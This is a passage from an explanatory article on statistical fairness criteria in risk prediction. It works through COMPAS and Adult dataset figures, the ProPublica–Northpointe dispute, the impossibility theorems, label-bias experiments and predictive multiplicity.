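| False negative rate | 38.4% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 77.5% |

Accuracy here differs by almost 16 points between Black and white defendants. The score missed a much larger share of the white defendants who were later charged with violence, but there were only 206 of them, so missing most hardly lowered accuracy for white defendants overall. Neither group's accuracy is good, since predicting no violent offence for anyone would have been right for 86 per cent of Black defendants and 91 per cent of white ones.

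### High accuracy with few positives on Adult

On Adult, the same arithmetic can give a model its highest accuracy on the groups it may serve worst. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression that was right for 85 per cent of people overall, 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. They note that this is unusual because machine learning models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. A reader who checked only accuracy by group might conclude that the model favours women and Black people.

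The reason is that few people in either group have the positive label. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 89th percentile for women and the 88th for Black people, so only about 11 per cent of women earned more than that. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore about 89 per cent accurate on women, but it misses every woman who earned more. If a lender offered loans only to people the model predicted to have high incomes, no woman would be offered one.

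For women, the logistic regression's accuracy of 92.7 per cent is less than four points above the constant predictor's. On all of Adult, the gap is about nine points, so by this measure the model learned less about women than about people in general.

We also cannot tell from an accuracy of 92.7 per cent how many high-earning women the model found. At that accuracy, it classifies 927 of the 1,000 women correctly. It could do this by getting all 890 lower earners right and finding only 37 of the 110 high earners, a true positive rate of 34 per cent. It could also do this by finding all 110 high earners, a true positive rate of 100 per cent, and wrongly predicting a high income for 73 of the lower earners.

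### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. Testing this means comparing positive predictive values, here the share of defendants with a medium or high score who had a new arrest. The share was 63.0 per cent for Black defendants and 59.1 per cent for white defendants. Researchers call equality on this measure predictive parity.

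A judge deciding on bail knows the defendant's score but not whether the police will arrest that person again. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a high score who are rearrested, so the judge can apply it to a defendant with a high score. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and nobody can identify them until the two-year follow-up ends. If a high score meant a 70 per cent chance of rearrest for one group and 50 per cent for another, a judge who wanted to treat equal risks equally would have to read the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

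Calibration is a closely related criterion that applies to each score separately. Among people who score 7, for instance, the same share of each group should have a new arrest. Chouldechova found that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race, and that it satisfies predictive parity whenever the cutoff between low and high risk is 4 or above.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose people with a score of 8 have a 60 per cent chance of rearrest in either group, and people with a score of 10 have an 80 per cent chance. If half of one group's high-risk members score 8 and half score 10, 70 per cent of them will be rearrested. If three quarters of the other group's high-risk members score 8 and the rest score 10, the figure is 65 per cent. The label "high risk" then corresponds to a different rearrest rate in each group, even though each score corresponds to the same rate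 in both.

The small difference in the COMPAS data, 63.0 against 59.1 per cent, is nearly two standard errors, so it may or may not be chance. It is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the score overstated the risk for Black defendants. ProPublica's analysis of the time until rearrest also found that Black defendants were rearrested at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. By Northpointe's standard, the score if anything slightly understated Black defendants' risk of arrest.

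ProPublica replied that the score works differently for the two groups, citing likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate. A likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how much a higher score should raise the odds of rearrest. It is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so the score carries more information about white defendants. In ProPublica's own table, a higher score raises the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. Black defendants with a higher score are therefore rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with one, although ProPublica concluded that the white defendants are more likely to reoffend.

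### Why the score could not satisfy both sides

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that, with base rates this far apart, a score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false positives a share (1 − p) × FPR. Among people with a positive prediction, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting that equal to the ratio of the two shares and rearranging gives:

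FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The relation holds for both groups in ProPublica's table:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do. The only way out is a PPV of 100 per cent, which means that the model never makes a false positive. (A model that makes no correct positive predictions also escapes, but is useless.)

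The false positive rate in the table is 1.91 times as high for Black defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The largest is 1.63, from the difference in base rates. The higher true positive rate contributes a factor of 1.38, since the cut-off also flags a larger share of the Black defendants who are rearrested. The slightly higher PPV partly offsets these, with a factor of 0.85.

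Chouldechova describes three responses, each of which gives up one of the equalities. The numbers below show how each would affect Black defendants if the results for white defendants stayed the same.

| What is equal | What gives way for Black defendants |
|---|---|
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate rises from 28 to 68 per cent |
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate is 38 per cent, against 23.5 for white defendants |
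| Both error rates | PPV rises to 70 per cent, against 59 for white defendants |

Under the first option, the score would identify only about 610 of the 1,901 Black defendants who had a new arrest, and its accuracy among Black defendants would drop to 54 per cent, barely better than predicting a new arrest for all of them. The second leaves a gap of 15 points in false positive rates. Chouldechova thinks the third may be the best choice in some cases. A court could bring the error rates closer together by setting a different cut-off for each group, and she shows that letting the predictive values differ by even 5 points allows many more combinations of error rates.

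These numbers are arithmetically consistent, but a real score may not be able to reach them. Under the third option, a higher score would also be a stronger sign of rearrest for a Black defendant than for a white one, a drawback ProPublica's critics would stress. Judges who treated everyone with that score alike would then be treating people of different average risk alike. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also used the Broward County data and found that imposing fairness constraints on pretrial release decisions can involve a large trade-off.

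### The same conflict for probabilities

Chouldechova's relation concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, 70 per cent have a positive label, and the same holds for every other score.
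- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative label have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive label have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to probabilities. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

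To prove this, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with a negative label, and y the average score of those with a positive label. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

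Suppose people who are rearrested have an average score of 0.60 in both groups. At the Broward County base rates, calibration then requires an average score of 0.42 for Black defendants who are not rearrested and 0.26 for white defendants who are not rearrested. A more accurate model could bring both averages closer to zero, but it could not make them equal unless it made no errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. On COMPAS the base rates differ by 12 points and the best models are wrong about one person in three, so neither exception applies. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates the risks instead of an algorithm.

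Demographic parity conflicts with calibration too. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. Even a perfect predictor would have a demographic parity gap of 12 points on these defendants. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 58.8 per cent of Black defendants and 34.8 per cent of white ones, which is a gap of 24 points and a disparate impact ratio of 0.63.

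### Which criterion matters

The mathematics doesn't determine which criterion a court should choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict. The base rates in these formulas are rates of recorded arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, the formulas still hold, but a calibrated score is calibrated to arrests rather than offending.

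The best argument for calibration is that a plainly fair procedure can violate the other criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each given a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's probability of heads and predicts heads if it is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the room does not affect the prediction.

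In Hedden's example, room A has twelve people with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight with a 12.5 per cent chance. Room B has ten people at 60 per cent and ten at 40 per cent. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, each room has ten heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
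| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Room B has more errors because its coins are closer to one half, which makes them harder to predict. Calling the predictor unfair to the people in room B seems odd, so Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates. Of eleven proposed criteria, the example rules out all but calibration as requirements of fairness. Predictive parity is among those ruled out, so the argument supports the claim that each score should mean the same thing across groups, but not Northpointe's narrower comparison of everyone above a cut-off.

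ProPublica also complained that COMPAS overpredicted rearrest for Black defendants (59 per cent predicted, 51 per cent rearrested) and underpredicted it for white defendants (35 per cent predicted, 39 per cent rearrested). A cut-off can produce these gaps, which look like bias in both directions, even from accurate probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51 per cent chance of rearrest, everyone in another has a 39 per cent chance, and no feature distinguishes people within either group. The most accurate rule predicts rearrest for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The false positive rates are then 100 per cent and zero, although the probabilities are exactly right.

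Hedden acknowledges that assigning people to rooms by lot involves no history of oppression and has no effect on their coins, whereas race affects both how people's lives go and what the records contain. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

Critics also doubt that calibrating a score by race makes it mean the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argues that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one that is calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for some other groups their members belong to. A high COMPAS score indicates roughly the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants, but a higher risk for men than for women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men with a high score were rearrested within two years, compared with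 47.5 per cent of women.

The best case for comparing error rates rests on what happens to people after the prediction. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A defendant who would not have been arrested again cares about the chance of being held anyway, and is not helped by a score that is equally reliable for both races. Among such defendants in Broward County, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a wrongly high score.

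Chouldechova used a simple penalty rule to quantify how a score with equal predictive value can still impose unequal burdens on people who behave alike. Under this rule, everyone with a high score gets the longer of two penalties. Among people who are not rearrested, the average difference between the groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score adds 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend 30 × (0.448 − 0.235) = 6.4 more days in jail on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Among people who are rearrested, Black defendants would spend 30 × (0.477 − 0.280) = 5.9 more days in jail on average. The rule is hypothetical, and judges who use COMPAS are not bound to follow the score.

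The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King to treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups. COMPAS produced 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. These ratios resemble those of a decision-maker who considers it more important to avoid wrongly releasing a Black defendant than a white one.

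The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. If the score had made errors at the white defendants' rates in both groups, it would have produced only 0.46 false positives per false negative among Black defendants, so the groups' ratios would have differed even with identical error rates.

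Much of the case for comparing error rates depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead of jail, a higher false positive rate would mean that more people received help they did not strictly need. Chouldechova limits her analysis to penalties for this reason. Calibration would matter for either use, since officials would still want to know what a score meant. But the 21-point gap in false positive rates would burden the group with the higher rate if high scores led to jail, and might benefit that group if they led to help.

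*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes responses to the impossibility results, including relaxing the definitions and prioritizing some measures over others. Two scholars object to focusing so much on the choice of formula. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma arises from judging a decision procedure in isolation, and proposes a "substantive" approach that also considers the surrounding inequalities and how decisions affect people. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. On that view, a county worried about wrongly jailing defendants might do more by changing what a high score leads to than by choosing between ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's.

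## What learners with similar accuracy do to each group

ProPublica's counts describe one score, so they show only one way of dividing errors between groups. Researchers who train their own models on the same data can compare many. Kher and colleagues trained the same 18 models on Adult, COMPAS and several other datasets to test a method for choosing the best model as new cases arrive. They list each model's accuracy and demographic parity gap.

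On Adult, the two groups are white and non-white people, and non-white people make up 14.6 per cent of the 19,537 test records. On COMPAS, the groups are Black and white defendants, and 39.6 per cent of the 2,112 defendants in the test set are white. Four of the models are ordinary learners that do not use race: gradient-boosted trees, a random forest (which averages many separately grown decision trees), logistic regression, and a single decision tree at most three splits deep.

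| Learner | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap (points) | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 87.47 | 9.46 | 66.48 | 22.20 |
| Random forest | 86.54 | 7.45 | 66.34 | 22.92 |
| Logistic regression | 85.43 | 9.15 | 67.05 | 26.20 |
| Shallow tree | 84.62 | 6.23 | 67.00 | 23.92 |

Accuracy predicts the size of the gap poorly. On Adult, boosted trees are two points more accurate than logistic regression, but their gaps differ by 0.3 points. The random forest is also more accurate than logistic regression but has a smaller gap. On COMPAS, logistic regression and the shallow tree differ by one in the number of defendants they classify correctly, out of 2,112, but their gaps differ by 2.3 points.

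The more accurate learners tend to have larger gaps. On each dataset, ranking the learners by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by gap, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. But four learners are too few to establish a rule, and results for another protected attribute show the opposite pattern. *CAFP* (2026), a paper on a fairness intervention, compares men with women on Adult and includes results for three learners without the intervention. Boosted trees had the highest accuracy (86.9 per cent) and the smallest gap (18.5 points), while the random forest had the lowest accuracy (84.1 per cent) and the largest gap (19.3 points).

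Leaving race out of the features does little to reduce the gap. When Kher and colleagues added race to the boosted trees' features, the gap rose only from 9.46 to 9.92 points on Adult and from 22.20 to 23.00 on COMPAS. The other features differ enough between the groups to produce nearly all of the gap.

### Why the same accuracy allows different gaps

Accuracy depends on the sum of a model's two kinds of error, while the gap depends on the difference between them. Suppose a model gives a wrong positive prediction to a share *fp* of a group and a wrong negative prediction to a share *fn*. Both are shares of the whole group, unlike the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

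error rate = fp + fn

share with a positive prediction = base rate + fp − fn

Boosted trees misclassify 12.5 per cent of people in Adult. If that error rate held in both groups, the share of each group with a positive prediction could be up to 12.5 points above or below its base rate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) puts the base rates at 25.4 per cent for white people and 15.3 per cent for non-white people. The gap in positive predictions could therefore range from 35 points in favour of white people to 15 points in favour of non-white people, all at the same accuracy. Learners that aim for accuracy are unlikely to reach those extremes, but an accuracy figure doesn't rule them out.

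A perfect model's gap would equal the difference in base rates, which is 10.1 points on Adult and 13.2 points on COMPAS. For COMPAS, Barach gives rearrest rates of 52.3 per cent for Black defendants and 39.1 per cent for white defendants. The four ordinary learners have slightly smaller gaps than a perfect model would on Adult and much larger ones on COMPAS. The excess on COMPAS probably comes from the decision threshold, which exaggerates differences in average risk when many people's estimated risks are near one half.

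### A model trained on biased labels

Kher and colleagues also made one model unfair on purpose. In the group with the lower base rate, they changed 40 per cent of the positive training labels to negative, then trained boosted trees with race as a feature. On Adult, this labels some high-income non-white people as low-income. On COMPAS, it labels some rearrested white defendants as not rearrested, which makes white defendants seem even less likely to be rearrested than they are. The test labels stayed correct.

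| Boosted trees with race as a feature | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap (points) | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 87.49 | 9.92 | 66.95 | 23.00 |
| Trained on the biased labels | 87.23 | 17.81 | 64.11 | 43.19 |

On Adult, the gap nearly doubles while accuracy falls by a quarter of a point. The biased model is still the fifth most accurate of the 18. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would prefer it to the random forest and the logistic regression, which were trained on the original labels.

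Accuracy barely changes because the bias affects so few records. Non-white people are 14.6 per cent of the test set and 15.3 per cent of them have high incomes, so high-earning non-white people are about 2.2 per cent of the records. A model that missed all of them and got everyone else right would be 97.8 per cent accurate.

We can estimate how many predictions changed by assuming that those for white people stayed the same. The test set has about 2,850 non-white people, so a 7.9-point increase in the gap means that about 225 of them lost a high-income prediction. Accuracy fell by 0.26 points, or about 51 more errors. This would happen if about 138 of the 225 really had high incomes, making their new predictions wrong, and the new predictions for the other 87 were correct.

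That split is plausible given how the threshold works. Changing 40 per cent of the positive labels to negative multiplies a non-white person's apparent chance of a high income by 0.6. The result stays above one half only if the true chance is above 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. The people who lose a positive prediction are therefore those whose true chance is between 50 and 83 per cent, and 138 out of 225, or 61 per cent, falls in that range. Predictions about such people are often wrong in either direction, so reversing them lowers accuracy only slightly, even though each reversal counts fully towards the gap.

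More generally, suppose a group makes up a share π of the population, and a model changes its predictions from positive to negative for a share *d* of that group. The group's rate of positive predictions falls by *d*, but accuracy changes by at most π × *d*. If π is 0.146, the gap can change by seven points or more when accuracy falls by one point.

The affected group is larger on COMPAS, where white defendants with a new arrest make up about 15 per cent of the records, seven times the share of high-earning non-white people on Adult. The same calculation suggests that about 169 white defendants were no longer predicted to be rearrested, or 8 per cent of the test set, compared with about 1 per cent on Adult. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which a careful researcher might notice, but that is small compared with the 20-point increase in the gap.

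Even these falls are visible only because the test labels are correct. In practice, whatever distorted the training labels would probably have distorted the test labels too. Suppose 40 per cent of the high-earning non-white people in the Adult test set were also labelled negative. About 55 of the 138 high earners who lost a positive prediction would then be mislabelled. The biased model would seem right about 142 of the 225 people and wrong about 83, and would score about 0.3 points higher than the model trained on the original labels.

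*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) introduced bias by changing anywhere from none to all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which gives rare and common labels equal weight. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, removing all of these positive labels lowered logistic regression's balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.73. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, it lowered a random forest's balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.57. Changing 20 per cent of these labels lowered balanced accuracy by 0.01 on Adult and left it at 0.69 on COMPAS. Balanced accuracy therefore reveals severe bias on COMPAS but can still miss substantial bias on either dataset.

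### What it costs to shrink the gap

Some of the other models are designed to reduce the gap. Kher and colleagues trained four versions of logistic regression with a penalty equal to a number η times the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual measure of error, so a larger η puts more weight on making those averages equal.

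| Penalty η | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap (points) | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.43 | 9.15 | 67.05 | 26.20 |
| 3 | 85.13 | 3.56 | 66.00 | 19.15 |
| 10 | 84.77 | 1.23 | 63.49 | 15.04 |
| 30 | 84.49 | 0.35 | 61.51 | 13.07 |
| 100 | 84.37 | 0.74 | 57.53 | 6.39 |

On Adult, a penalty of 30 removes almost the whole gap and lowers accuracy by less than one point. On COMPAS, the same penalty lowers accuracy by 5.5 points and only halves the gap. The strongest penalty lowers COMPAS accuracy by 9.5 points and still leaves a gap of six points. The resulting accuracy is less than five points above the 52.9 per cent that a constant predictor would reach on this test set.

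Some of the difference comes from arithmetic that applies to any learner. Even a perfect model would have to make mistakes to give two groups with different base rates the same share of positive predictions. It would make the fewest by changing predictions only in the smaller group. On Adult, this means wrong predictions for 10.1 per cent of non-white people, or 1.5 per cent of all records. On COMPAS, it means wrong predictions for 13.2 per cent of white defendants, or 5.2 per cent of all records. An imperfect model can sometimes lose less accuracy than this, as logistic regression does on Adult, because it can reverse predictions that were barely more likely to be right than wrong. But models on COMPAS start with a gap in positive predictions about twice the difference in base rates, so they have to change more predictions.

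The relationship between race and the other features probably matters too. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) generated artificial data with controlled correlations between the protected attributes and the other features. At the same level of fairness, their models were less accurate when the correlation was stronger. When a useful feature also carries information about group membership, limiting the influence of the group makes the feature less useful.

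COMPAS models are especially prone to this problem because most of their accuracy comes from age and earlier offences. Chouldechova's adjustment for these and two other factors reduced the racial difference in Northpointe's scores, which suggests that the factors carry some of the same information as race. Kher and colleagues used seven features on COMPAS, three of them counts of juvenile offences. The 11 features on Adult may make it easier for a model to rely on those that differ less by race.

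The penalised models also don't use race when making predictions, so they have to change how they weigh the features for everyone. A model with a separate threshold for each group could reverse only the predictions closest to the threshold in each group. Kher and colleagues found that such thresholds would equalise the groups' rates on three other datasets while lowering accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

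How much accuracy is lost in shrinking the gap depends on the method as well as the data. Six of the 18 models use the probabilities from boosted trees but move the single threshold that applies to everyone. On Adult, shrinking the gap to 1.3 points this way lowers accuracy to 79.5 per cent, while penalised logistic regression has a slightly smaller gap and 84.8 per cent accuracy. The penalty has no such advantage on COMPAS, where moving the threshold gives a gap of 12.6 points and 63.1 per cent accuracy, both slightly better than logistic regression with a penalty of 30. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of moving the threshold, since Kher and colleagues chose the threshold using the test data.

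Among these models, a COMPAS accuracy of about 64 per cent indicates very little about how a model treats the two groups. The model trained on biased labels has 64.1 per cent accuracy and a gap of 43 points, while one of the models with a moved threshold has 64.6 per cent accuracy and a gap of less than 16 points.

### How precisely a test set measures the gap

Kher and colleagues trained and tested their models on one split of each dataset, and a gap measured on one test set has a sampling error of its own. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, derive a general formula for it. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, with shares r₁ and r₂ receiving a positive prediction, it comes to:

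standard error of the gap = √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

The COMPAS test set has about 1,276 Black and 836 white defendants. If a model predicts rearrest for 52 per cent of the Black defendants and 28 per cent of the white ones, the gap is 24 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore extends about 4 points either way, making it twice as wide as the interval for accuracy on the same people. It is wider because the gap is a difference between two shares, each estimated from only part of the test set, while accuracy is a single share estimated from all of it.

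The gaps of the four ordinary learners on COMPAS span 4 points, so some of the differences between them may be noise. Testing the models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, as it does for accuracy. If logistic regression and boosted trees made different predictions for 10 per cent of each group, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 4-point difference would be strong evidence of a real one. If they made different predictions for 20 per cent, the standard error would be 2 points and the evidence would be borderline. The 0.7-point difference between boosted trees and the random forest could be luck in either case. On Adult, the interval for a single gap is about 1.3 points either way, so the 3.2-point difference between boosted trees and the shallow tree is unlikely to be luck.

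Repeated tests suggest that logistic regression tends to have a larger gap on COMPAS. In *CAFP*, its average gap by race was 23.6 points, compared with 18.3 for the random forest and 18.2 for boosted trees, although the three learners' accuracies were within half a point of each other. These models used race as a feature, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Kher and colleagues. The gaps had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points across runs, compared with less than 1.5 for accuracy, so a single run could have ranked the learners differently. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) likewise found that fairness measures varied more than performance measures in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data in turn.

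COMPAS may be too small to distinguish even models with quite different fairness targets. Panero and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with a limit on the influence of race, sex and age, where 0 allows none and 1 leaves the model unconstrained. They then refitted the models on new samples drawn from the data to see how much the coefficients varied. The intervals for models with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, although their best estimates were far apart. Overlapping intervals don't prove two models are the same, but they make it hard to claim one is fairer. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, the intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring limits.

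Small groups make the problem worse. Ferrara and colleagues split COMPAS and Adult at random 20 times and measured the gap for combinations of race, age and sex. For one small group on COMPAS, a rule that counts any gap above 10 points as unfair would have flagged about half of the splits. Their statistical test, which accounts for group size, gave the same result every time. However, the test can miss disadvantage in very small groups. If 90 per cent of the population receives a negative prediction, even a group whose members all receive negative predictions needs at least 35 members before the test can find that the model disadvantages it.

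### Other attributes and measures

Kher and colleagues compare groups in these two datasets only by race, which is especially incomplete for Adult. A logistic regression that Barach trained on Adult had a gap of 8.7 points by race and 17.0 points by sex. The actual difference in high-income rates is also larger by sex, with 30.4 per cent of men and 10.9 per cent of women earning more than $50,000.

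The choice of measure can change which dataset looks worse. Barach found a racial gap of 27.2 points on COMPAS, three times the gap on Adult. But the disparate impact ratio, which is lower when the disparity is larger, was 0.65 on COMPAS and 0.39 on Adult. Few people of any race are predicted to have a high income on Adult, so a difference of a few points is proportionally large.

Which learner has the smaller disparity can also depend on the fairness metric. In the comparison of men and women on Adult in *CAFP*, logistic regression had a slightly smaller demographic parity gap than the random forest, 18.7 points against 19.3. But its differences in true and false positive rates averaged 9.6 points, against 8.5 for the random forest.

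## How predictions and disparities change when a model is retrained

A model retrained with a different training sample, different age groups or a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) may be just as accurate as the original but make mistakes about different people. When models with nearly equal accuracy give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

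Suppose two models predict rearrest for the same ten people, four of whom have a new arrest.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Model A predicts | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Model B predicts | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

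Each model makes two false positives and one false negative, so their accuracy and error rates are identical. But they disagree about six of the ten people. Person 6 is high-risk under model A and low-risk under model B, although nothing about person 6 has changed.

Two models disagree most when they never make a mistake about the same person. The share of people they disagree about is then the sum of their error rates, so two models that are each wrong about 30 per cent of people would disagree about 60 per cent. Less accurate models can therefore disagree about more people. On COMPAS, where good models are wrong about one person in three, two of them could in principle disagree about two thirds of defendants. On Adult, two models with 87.5 per cent accuracy could disagree about at most a quarter of people.

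### Competing linear models on COMPAS

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much predictions differ between linear models with similar accuracy. These models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. On each of eight datasets about reoffending, they first used integer programming, a form of exhaustive optimisation, to find the linear model with the fewest errors on the training data. On COMPAS, this baseline misclassified about 32.7 per cent of the training rows and 33.4 per cent of the test rows. They then searched for competitors, which they defined as linear models whose training error was at most one percentage point higher than the baseline's. That margin is reasonable, since a one-point difference between models on a COMPAS test set could easily be luck.

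Marx and colleagues defined two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor reverses the baseline's prediction. For each person, they looked for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction, and they counted the person as ambiguous if the model's error was within the margin. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

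On COMPAS, 44 per cent of people could get a different prediction from at least one competitor (ambiguity), but switching to any single competitor would change at most 17 per cent of predictions (discrepancy). For the competitor that differed most from the baseline, predictions also differed on about 15 per cent of the test rows, so the differences aren't limited to the training data.

These are worst cases, because an exhaustive search turns up models that a developer is unlikely to find. Marx and colleagues also tried a cruder search, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights. Those models had an ambiguity of 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent. These lower figures are a better guide to the effect of adjusting ordinary settings. The 44 per cent figure is more relevant to a defendant who wants to know whether an equally defensible model would have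 reached a different result.

Conflicting predictions can also be more common in one group than in another. On ProPublica's data for violent rearrest, models within the one-point margin could give conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of Black defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants. Marx and colleagues had copied rows with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common. This changes the violent rearrest data a great deal, though they report that such copying had a negligible effect on their measures.

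More flexible learners may produce more conflicting predictions. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites 69.4 per cent for decision trees on COMPAS alongside the 44 per cent for linear models. The figures come from different studies, so some of the difference may be due to how each study counted conflicts. But a higher figure for trees is plausible, because a small change in the data can alter an early split and every split below it.

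### Measuring disagreement between scores

Ambiguity and discrepancy compare yes-or-no predictions, so a change in estimated risk from 49 to 51 per cent counts as much as a change from 10 to 90. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) proposed a measure that uses the estimated probabilities instead.

For each person, the measure takes the scores from all competing models and calculates how far apart they are:

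C = max over w of [min over q of Σ wᵢ × KL(sᵢ ‖ q)]

Rashomon Capacity = 2^C

Here sᵢ is the score from model i, and q is a central score chosen to be as close as possible to all of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights w add up to 1 and are chosen to make the spread as large as possible. For a yes-or-no label, the result is 1 if every model gives the same score and 2 if one model is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no". Some examples for a person with two competing scores:

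| Scores | Predictions at a threshold of one half | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | Different | 1.0002 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | Same | 1.07 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | Different | 1.09 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | Different | 1.44 |

The distinction matters on COMPAS because many defendants have estimated risks near one half, so the scores of some people in the 44 per cent may hardly change between models. However, Meyer and colleagues cite a study of three tabular datasets in which risk scores varied by more than 10 per cent for at least 82 per cent of cases.

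### Training the same learner 101 times

Marx and colleagues searched for different models using the same training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the training data and used the same learning algorithm each time. They created each new training set by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows at random from the original set, putting each back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some people then appear several times and others not at all. The researchers trained 101 models this way, tested them all on the same people, and repeated the experiment with ten different splits into training and test data.

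Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models give a person the same prediction. If B₁ of B models predict "yes" and B₀ predict "no", then:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models agree, 0.76 if they split 87 to 14, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which rows were in the training sample.

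The table shows the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75, meaning at least 15 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about them.

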